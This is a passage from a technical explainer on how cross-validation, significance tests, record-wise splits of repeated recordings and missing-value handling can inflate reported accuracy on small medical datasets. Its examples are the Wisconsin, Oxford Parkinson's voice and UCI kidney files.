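Repeating cross-validation reduces the error from how the patients are divided, but not the error from which patients are in the sample. Suppose that the sample contributes a standard error of 0.7 points and the division contributes 0.4 points. One round of cross-validation then has a standard error of 0.81 points (the square root of 0.7² + 0.4²), ten rounds have 0.71, and a thousand have 0.70. Ten repeats are worth doing because they take little computing time and make the result less dependent on one arbitrary division, but further repeats add almost nothing.

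Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured the remaining error by simulation. He generated small artificial datasets with two classes, estimated the accuracy of a support vector machine by cross-validation, and then tested it on 10,000 new cases to approximate its true accuracy. He did this 1,000 times for each sample size, with the task tuned so that the true accuracy was about 75%.

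Averaging over repeated splits made accuracy estimates more precise, but adding cases helped much more. With 100 cases, 90% of the estimates from leave-one-out cross-validation (where each fold is a single case) fell within about 10 percentage points of the true accuracy. Averaging 50 random splits, each with 20% of the cases held out for testing, narrowed this to about 8 points. With 1,000 cases, the margins were 2.9 points for leave-one-out and 2.1 for repeated splits.

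Varoquaux then replaced the trained model with a fixed rule, the best possible one given how he had generated the data. The cross-validation errors were still very similar, even though this rule did not vary with the training set. Most of the error therefore came from having few cases to test on. On brain-imaging datasets, the errors were at least 10 points in either direction, which suggests that the simulation did not overstate them.

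These figures are too large for the Wisconsin files, because accuracy varies less when it is close to 100%. At 97% accuracy, the binomial part of the error is about 0.4 times its size at 75%. But the methods people compare on those files also differ much less in accuracy.

### Why ten fold scores are not ten independent results

The ten accuracies from a ten-fold run come from classifiers trained on mostly the same data, although many researchers treat them as ten repetitions of an experiment. Any two training sets share 80% of the dataset, or eight ninths of each training set. Each test fold is also part of the training data for the other nine classifiers. Repeating the procedure adds more overlap because the same patients appear again in new test folds.

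To see what this does to the uncertainty, suppose that each fold score has variance σ² and that any two scores have correlation ρ. The average of k scores then has variance

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

Researchers don't know the true variance σ² of the scores, so they estimate it with S², the sample variance of the k scores. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that S² is on average only σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between scores. A positive correlation makes the scores more alike, which lowers S² while increasing the real uncertainty in their mean.

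If the scores from ten cross-validation folds have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of their average depends on how correlated the scores are. It is 0.63 points if they are uncorrelated, 0.92 points if the correlation is 0.1, and 2.1 points if the correlation is 0.5. The standard deviation is the same in all three cases, so it can't show which of them applies.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no formula gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of k-fold cross-validation under every distribution of the data. An estimate can still be useful, but it either depends on an assumption about the data, such as the size of the correlation, or has some bias, for instance by overestimating the variance.

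The usual confidence intervals from cross-validation can be too narrow. Bates and colleagues found that a nominal 95% interval may contain the true error rate far less than 95% of the time. They credit the biostatistician Frank Harrell with alerting them to such failures in logistic regression with many features. They propose adding another layer of cross-validation to estimate the variance.

### What the number after "±" measures

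Papers on these datasets often report accuracy in a form such as "97.0% ± 2.3%". The 2.3 is usually the standard deviation of the fold scores, which describes how much accuracy varies from fold to fold. Readers can easily mistake it for a margin of error, which would put the true accuracy between 94.7% and 99.3%.

The number after the "±" depends heavily on choices unrelated to how well the paper measured accuracy. If a classifier is right for 97% of the 569 patients in the diagnostic file, with errors scattered at random, that number could be any of the following.

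| What follows the "±" | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation over 5 folds of about 114 patients | 1.6 |
| Standard deviation over 10 folds of about 57 patients | 2.3 |
| Standard deviation over 569 folds of one patient | 17.1 |
| Standard deviation over 10 folds, divided by √10 | 0.7 |
| Standard deviation over 100 folds (ten repeats), divided by √100 | 0.2 |
| 95% margin of error from the binomial formula | 1.4 |

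The standard deviation over folds rises with the number of folds, because smaller folds give more erratic scores. Switching from five folds to ten will therefore make a paper's results look less certain, although the patients are the same. When cross-validation is repeated, dividing by the square root of the number of scores makes the results look more certain, again with the same patients. A thousand repeats of ten folds would reduce the 0.2 points to 0.02, equivalent to about a tenth of one patient.

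Varoquaux's simulation shows that error bars calculated from the scatter of cross-validation scores can be much too small. With 100 cases and 50 random splits, the calculated error bar was 2.0 points, while the actual one was 8.1. For leave-one-out cross-validation, the calculated bar was 7.4 points and the actual one 10.3.

### New seeds and new splits

In some papers the "±" comes from "repeated runs", and its meaning then depends on what changed between them.

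Some researchers keep one split and repeat the training with a new random seed each time. The standard deviation across runs then measures only the randomness of training, such as a neural network's starting weights. It will be zero or close to zero for logistic regression, which normally reaches the same solution from any starting point. Thirty runs on one test set of 114 patients could give "98.2% ± 0.0%", although the standard error from having so few patients is more than one percentage point.

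The training seed matters for neural networks. Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, retrained published algorithms for finding prostate cancer, finding pancreatic cancer and judging lung nodules. They trained each algorithm seven or ten times on identical data and tested every run on the same set of cases, with 300 to 602 cases per set. The AUC of the best and worst runs differed by 2.3% for prostate cancer, 3.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.7% for lung nodules. Each run already averaged at least five networks, which should have smoothed out some of the randomness.

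Bosma and colleagues then compared runs of the same method, using a common test that resamples the test cases. Since the method was the same, about 5% of comparisons should have been significant at the 5% level, but 15% were (26 of 174). The test accounts for the limited number of test patients but treats each trained network as fixed, so it can detect that one network is better than another even when they differ only in their random seed. A researcher who had changed the method between two such runs would probably have attributed the improvement to that change.

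If the researcher draws a new split for each run, as Patgiri and colleagues did 100 times on the diagnostic file, the standard deviation across runs also reflects which patients happened to be in the test set. It is a reasonable guide to how far off the accuracy from a single split can be, though slightly too small because every split draws on the same 569 patients. It is not the standard error of the average over the 100 splits. Dividing it by 10, the square root of the number of splits, doesn't give that standard error either, because the splits overlap.

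Many programs use one seed for both the split and the model, so the standard deviation across runs mixes variation from the two. Separating them requires running several model seeds on each of several splits, but either way, the runs all use the same patients.

### A correction for the overlap

Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a simple adjustment that researchers still use. If S² is the variance of J scores from repeated training and testing, the naive variance of their average is S²/J. The corrected variance is

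S² × (1/J + test size / training size).

The extra term follows from the formulas for correlated scores if we assume that the correlation ρ equals the fraction of the data in each test set. The variance of the average divided by the expected value of S² is 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ), and under that assumption ρ/(1 − ρ) is the test size divided by the training size.

For ten repeats of ten-fold cross-validation, J is 100 and the test set is one ninth the size of the training set. The corrected formula therefore multiplies S² by 0.01 + 0.111 = 0.121, rather than the naive formula's 0.01. The standard errors are the square roots, 0.348 × S and 0.1 × S, so the corrected one is about 3.5 times as large.

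With the 2.3-point standard deviation from the table, the corrected standard error is 0.8 points and the naive one is 0.23. The corrected value is close to the 0.72 points that the binomial formula gives for 569 patients. More repeats would hardly reduce the corrected standard error, which would still be 0.75 points with unlimited repeats, because the second term does not depend on J.

The correction can reverse a conclusion. Suppose two methods differ by an average of 0.5 points over the 100 folds, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2 points. A naive t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error, gives 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and a p-value of about 0.01. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good.) The corrected test gives 0.5/0.70 = 0.72 and a p-value of about 0.47.

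Nadeau and Bengio's assumption about the correlation is a convenient guess, since the real value depends on the data and the algorithm. In Varoquaux's simulation, with 50 splits and 20% of the data held out, the true error bar was about 3.8 times the naive one, close to the 3.7 that the formula predicts. Zeng and colleagues found the formula less dependable over a wider range of tasks.

### Five repeats of two folds

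Thomas Dietterich proposed a different safeguard in 1998, the *5×2 test*. The researcher divides the file into random halves, trains both methods on the first half and tests them on the second, then swaps the halves. This gives two differences in accuracy, d₁ and d₂. The researcher does this five times and calculates s² = (d₁ − d₂)²/2 for each repeat. The test statistic is

t = (the first difference from the first repeat) / √(average of the five values of s²).

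The result is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 2.57 away from zero, the threshold for a t distribution with five degrees of freedom.

Within each repeat, the two training sets share no patients, which removes the heavy overlap that makes ten-fold scores look too consistent. Because the number of repeats is fixed, a researcher also cannot add rounds until the p-value falls below 0.05.

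This protection has two drawbacks. The test uses only one of the ten differences in the numerator, so it wastes much of the information about which method is better. It also trains each classifier on half the file, about 284 patients in the diagnostic Wisconsin data, and the method that performs better with 284 might not do so with 569. In Zeng and colleagues' simulations, the 5×2 test kept false positives at the intended 5% but missed more real differences than the corrected t-test did.

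### Two classifiers built to be equally good

These tests are hard to judge on real methods because nobody knows which method is truly better. Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues avoided this problem in *Statistical variability in comparing accuracy of neuroimaging based classification models* (*Scientific Reports*, August 2025) by constructing pairs of classifiers in which neither had a built-in advantage. They trained a logistic regression and drew a random number for each of its weights. They then added these numbers to the weights to make one classifier and subtracted them to make the other.

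They did this with brain scans for three tasks: telling 222 Alzheimer's patients from 222 healthy people, 300 people with autism from 300 without, and 500 boys from 500 girls. For each task they varied the number of folds from 2 to 50 and the number of repeats from 1 to 10. They ran each combination 100 times and counted how often a paired t-test on the fold scores gave a p-value below 0.05.

Repeating cross-validation more times produced more "significant" differences. In the boys-and-girls task, going from one repeat to ten raised the share of significant results by 49 percentage points on average, while going from 2 folds to 50 raised it by 7 points. Every run used the same people, so the additional certainty came from counting them more than once.

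Nadeau and Bengio's correction made the p-values more conservative, but they still depended on the setup. Fifty folds gave lower p-values than two folds in all three tasks, and the share of significant results was highest with many folds and many repeats. Jafrasteh and colleagues saw similar patterns with small neural networks, and with an artificial dataset of 10,000 cases that the classifiers labelled with about 92% accuracy. With 100,000 cases, the number of repeats mattered less.

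Each pair of classifiers kept the same random numbers through all its folds and repeats. The two are equally good on average over many draws of those numbers, but in any one pair, one will be slightly better. Some of the significant results may therefore reflect small real differences, so the counts are not strictly false positive rates. They still show that whether a difference comes out significant depends on the number of folds and repeats, which should not decide whether one classifier is better than another.

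The team also examined two tests that work on individual cases and need only one round of cross-validation. McNemar's test compares how many cases only the first classifier gets right with how many only the second gets right, and DeLong's test compares two AUCs. The results of both tests depended less on the number of folds than the t-test results did. DeLong's test produced the fewest significant differences overall and the uncorrected t-test the most, although the order changed with the setup.

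Jafrasteh and colleagues then compared five ordinary classifiers: a random forest, a support vector machine, nearest neighbours, a small neural network and logistic regression. They compared each pair 100 times, applying four significance tests to each of 25 combinations of folds and repeats. In the boys-and-girls task, where average accuracies ran from 59% to 72%, nearly every pair differed significantly in at least one comparison, but no pair did in all 100. In the Alzheimer's task, average accuracies ran only from 78% to 80%, yet some combinations still gave a significant difference. A researcher who tried several setups could probably find one that favoured the new method.

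### How often papers use tests that ignore the overlap

Zeng and colleagues measured false positives more directly. They took samples of 100 to 2,000 cases from four large datasets, made two copies of each sample, and randomly scrambled the same share of labels in each. They then trained the same algorithm on both copies and tested it on the original labels. Neither copy was expected to give better results, so a sound test should find a significant difference no more than 5% of the time.

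Averaged over 420 simulated scenarios, the ordinary t-test on ten-fold scores found a significant difference between two equally good methods about 19% of the time. When the ten folds were repeated 30 times, the rate was 77%. Equally good methods will almost always differ slightly on any one dataset, and because the t-test treats every repeat as new data, any such difference becomes significant with enough repeats. With the Nadeau-Bengio correction, the false positive rate was clearly above 5% in 44% of scenarios with ten folds and in 19% with five. In a second kind of simulation, the correction worked as intended.

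Zeng and colleagues also reviewed 210 studies, published in leading journals between June 2020 and June 2025, that tested differences between models on cross-validation scores. Of these, 204 (97%) used a test that assumes independent folds. They say some of their own earlier work made the same mistake. They caution that an invalid test doesn't make a finding false, since a large difference may survive a better test, and that the accuracies are still valid estimates if nothing else went wrong.

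Zeng and colleagues found that DeLong's test gave 21% false positives after one round of ten-fold cross-validation on one of their datasets, compared with 13% for the t-test. DeLong's test assumes independent predictions, but cross-validated predictions come from classifiers that share most of their training data. This finding conflicts with advice from Jafrasteh and colleagues, who suggest McNemar's or DeLong's test for cross-validation on a single dataset because the results vary little with the number of folds. A test can be stable in this way and still produce too many false positives.

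McNemar's test has the same weakness when a researcher pools the cases from all folds. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* used it this way on 1,000 samples in five folds. After a reviewer objected that the training sets for any two folds shared three of their four parts, the authors reclassified the result as exploratory.

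## Recordings of the same person in training and test data

The usual confidence intervals and significance tests for accuracy assume that each row is a separate case. In the Oxford voice file, the 195 rows come from just over 30 people, who each made six or seven recordings. If a researcher assigns rows to the training and test sets at random (a *record-wise split*), most people will have recordings in both. A *subject-wise split* keeps all of a person's recordings in the same set.

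Overlap is almost unavoidable in a record-wise split. If a person has six recordings and one is in a test set containing 20% of the rows, on average four of the other five will be in the training set. The chance that none of them is there is about one in 4,300. All six have the same label, because a person either has Parkinson's disease or does not. The training data therefore contain the correct label for nearly every speaker in the test set. This is a form of *data leakage*, in which a model is trained on information it would not have for a new patient.

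### How many people are in the file

Sources disagree about the number of people in the dataset. Little and colleagues list 31 in their paper, 23 with Parkinson's and eight without, as does the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Oxford Parkinson's Disease Detection Dataset* (2008) for the total. But *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) gives 32, of whom 24 had the disease.

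Both counts fit the 195 rows. If the eight healthy people made six recordings each, the other 147 recordings could come from 24 people, three of whom made a seventh, or from 23 people, nine of whom did. A 2010 study that held out one person at a time counted 32 people, three of them with seven recordings. That study and Chaibub Neto and colleagues both had to group the rows by person, so 32 is probably right for the downloadable file. The first column identifies the speaker, so anyone can check.

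UCI's page mentions that column but does not warn users to keep each person's recordings together. A later UCI voice dataset, *Parkinson Dataset with replicated acoustic features* (2019), has 240 rows from 80 people, and its notes do warn users not to treat the rows as independent.

### Matching speakers instead of detecting disease

In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) use four imaginary people and one feature, walking speed, to explain the problem. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two with Parkinson's walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person has ten records, all with that person's speed.

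Suppose a record-wise split puts nine of the slow healthy person's records in the training set and one in the test set. The classifier learns from the nine to label 0.4 as "healthy", so it classifies the tenth correctly. The same happens with the other three people, so accuracy is 100%.

In a subject-wise split, all ten of the slow healthy person's records are in the test set, and the training data contain nobody who walks at 0.4. The closest speeds, 0.2 and 0.6, both belong to patients, so the classifier will probably label the records "Parkinson's". Saeb and colleagues put the accuracy at roughly 50%, which is no better than guessing. Walking speed did not separate the sick from the healthy in this group, but it did identify each person, which was enough to classify the records correctly in the record-wise split.

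*Things to Consider When Automatically Detecting Parkinson's Disease* (2022) points out that some acoustic features common in this research also work well for recognizing speakers. One of the 22 features in the Oxford file is the speaker's average pitch. Little and colleagues left it out of their classifier because it depends on gender and differs between individuals, but a researcher who uses all 22 columns includes it.

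Some algorithms benefit more than others from having recordings of the same person in both training and test data. A single straight boundary cannot easily pick out 32 separate speakers, while a nearest-neighbour classifier only has to find another recording by the same person and copy its label. A record-wise comparison may therefore rank methods partly by how well they tell speakers apart, which doesn't help diagnose a new patient.

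### The voice file tested both ways

*Detecting Parkinson's disease from sustained phonation and speech signals* (Vaiciukynas, Verikas and colleagues, 2017) cites the 2010 study for a direct comparison on the Oxford data. A support vector machine with four features scored 92.75% when a person's recordings could be in both the training and test data, and 81.53% when the researchers held out one person at a time. The paper labels the first result "leave-one-out", but it came from bootstrap resampling of the recordings, the procedure Little and colleagues had used.

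An accuracy of 81.53% means that the classifier got 159 of the 195 recordings right. Always answering "Parkinson's" gets 147 right. The difference is 12 recordings, about as many as two people made.

Shared speakers may not explain the whole gap of 11 points. The 2010 study describes a bootstrap in which each round drew 195 recordings with replacement for training and then tested on all the original recordings. About 63% of the test recordings would then have been in the training set too. The lower figure was also probably somewhat inflated, as the researchers acknowledged, because they used the whole file to rank the features and set up the classifier.

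The same study retested the four features that Little and colleagues had selected. Accuracy with these features had been 91.4% using the bootstrap, but it fell to 65.1% when the classifier was tested on people who were not in its training data. It classified 127 recordings correctly, 20 fewer than if it had always answered "Parkinson's". The classifier weighted errors on healthy recordings three times as heavily as errors on Parkinson's recordings, which can lower overall accuracy, so the features may still contain some information about the disease. But the result does not support 91.4% as an estimate of accuracy for new patients.

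Accuracy in that retest also varied between people, with a standard deviation of 36 points. The classifier tended to get nearly all of a person's recordings right or nearly all wrong, so six recordings from one speaker provide little more evidence than one. Treating all 195 recordings as independent gives a standard error of 3.4 points for the 65.1% accuracy, but calculating it from the accuracies of the 32 people gives 6.3 points.

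Papers on the Oxford file have reported much higher accuracies. Vaiciukynas and colleagues list results from 91.4% to 99.49%, and three papers with 100%. An accuracy of 99.49% would be one error in 195 recordings. They suspect that these papers did not keep each person's recordings together, but they infer this from missing details in the papers and did not rerun the experiments. Even so, a reader can't treat 99.49% as an improvement on 81.53% without knowing how each team split the data.

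### Shuffling the diagnoses

Chaibub Neto and colleagues devised a way to measure *identity confounding*, their term for how much a classifier benefits from recognising people. The method works on any dataset where each person has several records and a single diagnosis.

To test whether a classifier is recognizing people rather than disease, researchers can first shuffle the diagnoses between people. If person 2 had Parkinson's and person 5 did not, the shuffle might swap the labels on all of their recordings. The labels now have no systematic connection with the disease, but each person's recordings still share the same label, so a classifier can still succeed by linking a voice to a label.

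The team then split the recordings record-wise, trained a random forest on the shuffled diagnoses and measured its AUC on the test recordings, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. They repeated this 1,000 times. The classifier could not learn anything real about Parkinson's from shuffled diagnoses, so an average AUC well above 0.5 had to come from recognising people.

Shuffling each recording's label separately would not detect whether the same person's recordings are in both the training and test data. One person's recordings would then have conflicting labels, so recognising the speaker would no longer help predict the label, and the average AUC would be about 0.5 even with this overlap.

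A second comparison shows whether the classifier has also learned something about the disease. The researcher trains it on the true diagnoses with the same kind of split and calculates the share of the 1,000 shuffled AUCs that are at least as high as the resulting AUC. This share is a p-value. If the AUC from the true diagnoses is no higher than most of the shuffled ones, there is little sign that the classifier has learned anything about Parkinson's.

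The shuffled AUCs were centred well above 0.5 on the Oxford file and on another UCI voice dataset, which has 26 recordings from each of 40 people. They were widely spread on both because the test sets were small.

The clearest results came from mPower, a smartphone study in which thousands of volunteers recorded their voices. The analysis used 11 men with Parkinson's and 11 without, matched for age, each with at least 100 recordings. With shuffled diagnoses, the AUC centred on 0.95, and the AUC with the true diagnoses fell in the middle of the shuffled results. A paper that reported only the result for the true diagnoses would seem to describe an excellent test for Parkinson's.

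A classifier tested on a record-wise split can recognise people and still have learned something about the disease. This happened in a task where 22 volunteers tapped on the phone's screen. The AUCs with shuffled diagnoses were also far above 0.5, but the AUC with the true diagnoses was in the upper tail of their distribution.

The shuffled AUCs fell as the number of people rose (from 22 to 42 and then 240 for the voice task). Chaibub Neto and colleagues attribute this to more people being harder to tell apart. The larger groups also included people with fewer recordings (the minimum per person fell from 100 to 50 and then 10), which probably also lowered the AUCs. The AUCs still stayed above 0.5 with 240 people, and the Oxford file has far fewer people.

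### The dispute over subject-wise splits

Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 papers that used smartphones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes. They found that 28 had used record-wise cross-validation, which can put recordings of the same person in both training and test data, and 34 had used subject-wise cross-validation, which keeps each person's recordings together. Among the 47 papers with usable accuracies, the median error was 5.6% for record-wise papers and 13.0% for subject-wise ones. These papers tackled different problems, so the choice of split may not explain the whole difference. Other researchers cited the two groups of papers about equally often.

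They also compared the two methods on a dataset in which 30 people carried a phone while doing six activities, such as walking and sitting. They trained a random forest to identify the activity. With record-wise splits, its error was about 2% regardless of how many people they included. With subject-wise splits, the error was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% as more were added. Everyone did all six activities, so recognising a person did not reveal the activity, but having other recordings of that person in the training data still helped.

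Max Little, who had led the Oxford voice study, reviewed the paper for the journal and disagreed with its recommendation. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) presents Little's objections, a second reviewer's view and a reply from Saeb's team.

Little agreed that complex classifiers can learn to identify individual people, but argued that subject-wise splitting is the wrong remedy. Cross-validation theory assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. Clinical recordings often cluster by person. If a researcher holds out a whole person, the test set consists entirely of a cluster that the training set lacks, so the two no longer match. The classifier may then *underfit*, meaning that it misses part of the real pattern because the training set has no examples of it. On this view, the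 subject-wise score could be too low, rather than the record-wise score too high.

Little also questioned whether one person's recordings depend on each other. In a set of Parkinson's voice data, the average correlation between a person's successive recordings was only 0.06. Little further objected that scores vary widely when there are few people to hold out, and that subject-wise splitting leaves other confounds in place. If the healthy volunteers are younger than the patients, for example, a classifier can score well by detecting age. Little suggested trying both splits and, if the results differ, finding the confound and fixing it.

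The low correlation does not justify the record-wise split, because two recordings may vary independently around a speaker's usual voice and still be much more similar to each other than to anyone else's. A classifier trained on the speaker's other recordings and diagnosis can use that similarity, but a doctor seeing a new patient has no earlier recordings with a known diagnosis.

The argument about mismatched data depends on whom the classifier will assess. If it will only assess people already in the dataset, randomly chosen recordings are a fair sample of its future work. If it will assess new patients, the training data will contain no recordings of them, and the test should measure any drop in accuracy that results.

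Gaël Varoquaux, the second reviewer, similarly argued that the intended use of a clinical tool should determine how the data are split. A tool that diagnoses new patients should be tested on people who are absent from the training data. A tool that predicts the course of a disease from a patient's own history may train on that patient's earlier measurements and should be tested on later ones. Saeb and colleagues agreed, and added that a random record-wise split is wrong for the second use too, because it lets the classifier train on measurements taken after the ones it is tested on.

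Only the subject-wise split matches a realistic use of the Oxford study's file. The label is whether the person has Parkinson's, and it is the same for all of that person's recordings, so there would be nothing left to predict for someone whose diagnosis is already known. The study's title refers to "telemonitoring", which could wrongly suggest that the classifier is for patients whom doctors already know.

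### Checking both estimates against new people

If Little's account of underfitting were the main explanation, subject-wise cross-validation should give a higher error than the classifier later has on new people. Saeb and colleagues tested this in a simulation. They generated data for 4 to 32 simulated people, half of them ill, with separate settings for how much people differed and how much one person's records varied. They tested the classifiers on ten new people from the same simulated population. The subject-wise error was close to the error on the new people, while the record-wise error was much too low.

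A simulation reflects its designers' assumptions, and Little called this one a toy model. Tougui, Jilbab and El Mhamdi (2021), in *Impact of the Choice of Cross-Validation Techniques on the Results*, ran a similar check on real voice recordings from mPower. They took two recordings from each person, 4,926 in all, with equal numbers of people with and without Parkinson's. They set aside a third of the data, keeping each person's two recordings together, and used the rest for cross-validation.

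A support vector machine had an estimated accuracy of about 73.5% under record-wise cross-validation and 62% to 63% under subject-wise cross-validation. Compared with its accuracy on people held out from cross-validation, these estimates were about 20 and 10 percentage points too high, which implies a true accuracy of around 53%, barely better than guessing. For a random forest, the record-wise estimate was off by more than 25 points and the subject-wise estimate by about 3.

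For the support vector machine, then, even the subject-wise estimate was too high, whereas underfitting would have made it too low. The experiment also shows that only two recordings per person were enough for leakage to raise the estimate by about 11 points.

Underfitting in a subject-wise split cannot explain why a record-wise split gives an AUC of 0.95 when the diagnoses are randomly shuffled. Chaibub Neto and colleagues did find signs of underfitting when they split by person, so Little was right that it occurs. They argue for fixing this by recruiting more people, because a larger training set is less likely to lack an important part of the pattern.

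Later evidence supports Little's warning about other confounds. In *Classification of Parkinson's Disease from Voice*, Brenner, van Alen and colleagues (2023) used the mPower recordings to measure how accuracy changed when they split the data by person and then balanced the groups. To balance them, they removed participants until the two classes were equal in size and similar in age and gender. For comparison, they also removed the same share of the data at random. These are the accuracies of a support vector machine with one of their four feature sets.

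| Data and validation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All data, ordinary cross-validation | 83.2% |
| All data, each person's recordings kept together | 71.3% |
| Random half of the data | 70.2% |
| Half of the data, balanced | 61.4% |
| Random fifth of the data | 67.8% |
| Fifth of the data, balanced | 56.2% |

Keeping each person's recordings together in either the training or the test set lowered accuracy by 12 points, and balancing the groups lowered it by another 9 to 12 points compared with random subsets of the same size. Part of the second drop occurred because the classes were now equal in size, so always guessing the same class scores only 50%. The rest suggests that the classifier had been using age and gender. A subject-wise split alone would not have revealed this, because older patients in the training set help a classifier recognise older patients in the test set even when they are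 different people.

### A subject-wise split with nine test people

Some recent papers on the Oxford file do split the data by person. In *Stacked Ensemble Learning for Classification of Parkinson's Disease Using Telemonitoring Vocal Features*, Omodunbi, Olawade and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier work for putting the same person's recordings in both training and test data, and describe a split with 22 people for training and nine for testing. Their method uses logistic regression to combine the predictions of four standard algorithms, then diagnoses each person by a majority vote over that person's recordings.

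The combined method classified seven of the nine people correctly, an accuracy by person of 77.8%. It was right about six of the seven people with Parkinson's and one of the two healthy people. Labelling everyone a patient would also get seven right, because seven had the disease. Unlike that rule, the method identified one healthy person, but it missed one patient.

The combined method classified seven of nine test subjects correctly, so the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy is 45% to 94%. Its specificity is based on one correct result out of two, with an interval of 9% to 91%. The best single algorithm had an accuracy of 66.7%, so the combined method's 11.1-point advantage is a difference of one person. Omodunbi and colleagues acknowledge that having nine test subjects limits the statistical significance of their findings.

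The recording counts also raise doubts about how the team split the data. The paper gives 34 recordings for the six healthy people in the training set and 14 for the two in the test set. If everyone made at least six recordings, as Chaibub Neto and colleagues report, six people must have made at least 36. The test set has 45 recordings from people with Parkinson's and 14 from healthy people, almost exactly what the team would get by randomly choosing 30% of the recordings from each group.

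The paper's summary of the algorithm describes a split of that kind and doesn't mention keeping each person's recordings together. The main text clearly describes a split by person, and the paper calls its analysis "corrected", so the summary and the counts may be left over from an earlier version. If the team did split the rows at random, the classifier was trained on recordings from the nine people, and the 77.8% is not an estimate for unseen patients.

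Splitting the recordings by person would still leave very few people to test. Holding out each of the 32 people in turn would test everyone, but if about 80% of them were classified correctly, the standard error would be 7 percentage points. Only eight of the 32 are healthy, so misclassifying one of them would lower specificity by 12.5 percentage points.

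## Differences in preprocessing and in the version of the dataset

Each row of the kidney file describes a different person, so a random split cannot put the same patient in both the training and test sets. Accuracy on this file changes with how researchers prepare the data before training, starting with how they treat blank cells. Only 158 of the 400 rows have a value in every column.

Missing values are far more common among people with the disease. *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification*, a re-analysis by Yang and Zhao, finds that 43 people with chronic kidney disease (17% of that group) and 115 people without it (77%) have complete rows. People with the disease have an average of 3.6 missing values per row, compared with 0.7 for people without it.

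| Column | Blank among 250 with the disease | Blank among 150 without |
|---|---|---|
| Red blood cells in urine | 143 | 9 |
| Potassium | 83 | 5 |
| Sodium | 82 | 5 |
| Hemoglobin | 46 | 6 |
| Serum creatinine | 12 | 5 |

A rule can therefore do well without using any of the measured values. Predicting "disease" for every row with a blank cell and "healthy" for every other row is correct for the 207 sick people with blanks and the 115 healthy people without them, or 322 of 400 (80.5%). Always predicting "disease", the majority class, is correct for 62.5%. Yang and Zhao trained two standard classifiers on only 24 yes-or-no markers of which cells were blank, and they reached 81.3% and 82.0% accuracy in cross-validation.

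Nobody has documented why the missing values follow this pattern. The hospital may have ordered different tests for different patients, or someone may have copied the two groups from different records. A hospital with different practices would have a different pattern of missing values, so any accuracy that depends on this one may disappear there.

### Dropping the incomplete rows, or filling them in

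The simplest way to handle missing values is to delete every incomplete row. In this dataset, that lowers the proportion of people who are sick from 62.5% to 27.2%, and accuracy changes with that proportion. A classifier with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 100% would have an accuracy of 97.5% on the full file and 98.9% on the complete rows, although it is no better at recognising either group.

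The patients who remain after incomplete rows are deleted also seem easier to classify. Yang and Zhao compared 81 combinations of algorithm, feature set and treatment of missing values. Eight of them scored 100% in repeated cross-validation, and all eight used data with the incomplete rows deleted. Extra Trees, a method related to the random forest, scored 100% with those rows deleted and 99.1% with all patients included. It also classified all 46 complete rows in the held-out data correctly, but that result is still compatible with a true accuracy of 92.3%. A score of 100% after deleting rows is a result on an easier problem than a score of 99% on all 400 people.

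Filling each blank with the column's average keeps every patient in the dataset, but it does not fully hide which values were missing. *Chronic Kidney Disease Early Diagnosis Enhancing by Using Data Mining Classification* (Moreno-Sanchez, 2021) gives the average sodium level as 137.53. Mean filling would put that number in 87 rows, 82 of them for sick patients. Real measurements rarely equal the average exactly, so a decision tree can isolate the filled rows with one cut just below 137.53 and another just above it.

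Filling in missing values can also have the opposite effect. In categorical columns, researchers usually insert the most common value. For red blood cells that value is "normal", so this method records "normal" for 143 sick people whose result is unknown. Still, the choice among ordinary filling methods made little difference on this file. Yang and Zhao filled the numeric blanks 20 different ways and averaged the predictions, which changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points compared with filling them once.

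*Class-wise filling*, which replaces a blank with the average among people who have the same diagnosis, is much more dangerous. The 82 sick people without a sodium value all get one number, and the five healthy people get another. The classifier only has to learn which number goes with which diagnosis, because the same two numbers appear in the test rows.

Yang and Zhao did not test this method, but their counts give a rough idea of how much it could reveal. In their data, 242 rows have at least one blank. If a classifier detected the filled value in all of these and labelled the 158 complete rows "healthy", which is correct for 115 of them, it would classify 242 + 115 = 357 people correctly, or 89.3%, without using any measurement. This is a worst case, because the most common entry in a column of categories does not stand out as a filled value.

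Filling in missing values with class averages is still a problem when the averages come from the training rows alone, because the researcher has to look up each test patient's diagnosis to choose which average to use. A doctor couldn't do this for a new patient, whose diagnosis isn't known yet.

### Features that help define the disease

Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease partly from creatinine, which they use to calculate the filtration rate, and from urine albumin. The dataset includes both measurements. *Diagnosing and Characterizing Chronic Kidney Disease with Machine Learning* (Figueroa, Etim and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual signs as a filtration rate under 60 and a urine albumin-to-creatinine ratio over 30, both lasting three months or more.

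The file contains only part of the information needed to diagnose chronic kidney disease. It records albumin as a grade from 0 to 5. The hospital collected the data in about two months, with one row per person, so the file can't show whether an abnormal result lasted for three months. The UCI Machine Learning Repository doesn't give criteria for the "ckd" and "notckd" labels either.

Figueroa and colleagues report 99.4% to 100% accuracy on this file, and Moreno-Sanchez reports 100% with 12 of the 24 features. Both describe their work as a step towards early detection. But a classifier given the patient's creatinine and albumin is closer to confirming a diagnosis than to predicting one, so high accuracy is much less surprising.

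Yang and Zhao removed such features in groups and retrained the same Extra Trees model on the same folds to see how much the accuracy depended on them.

| Features available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 24 | 99.1% |
| Without creatinine and blood urea | 98.9% |
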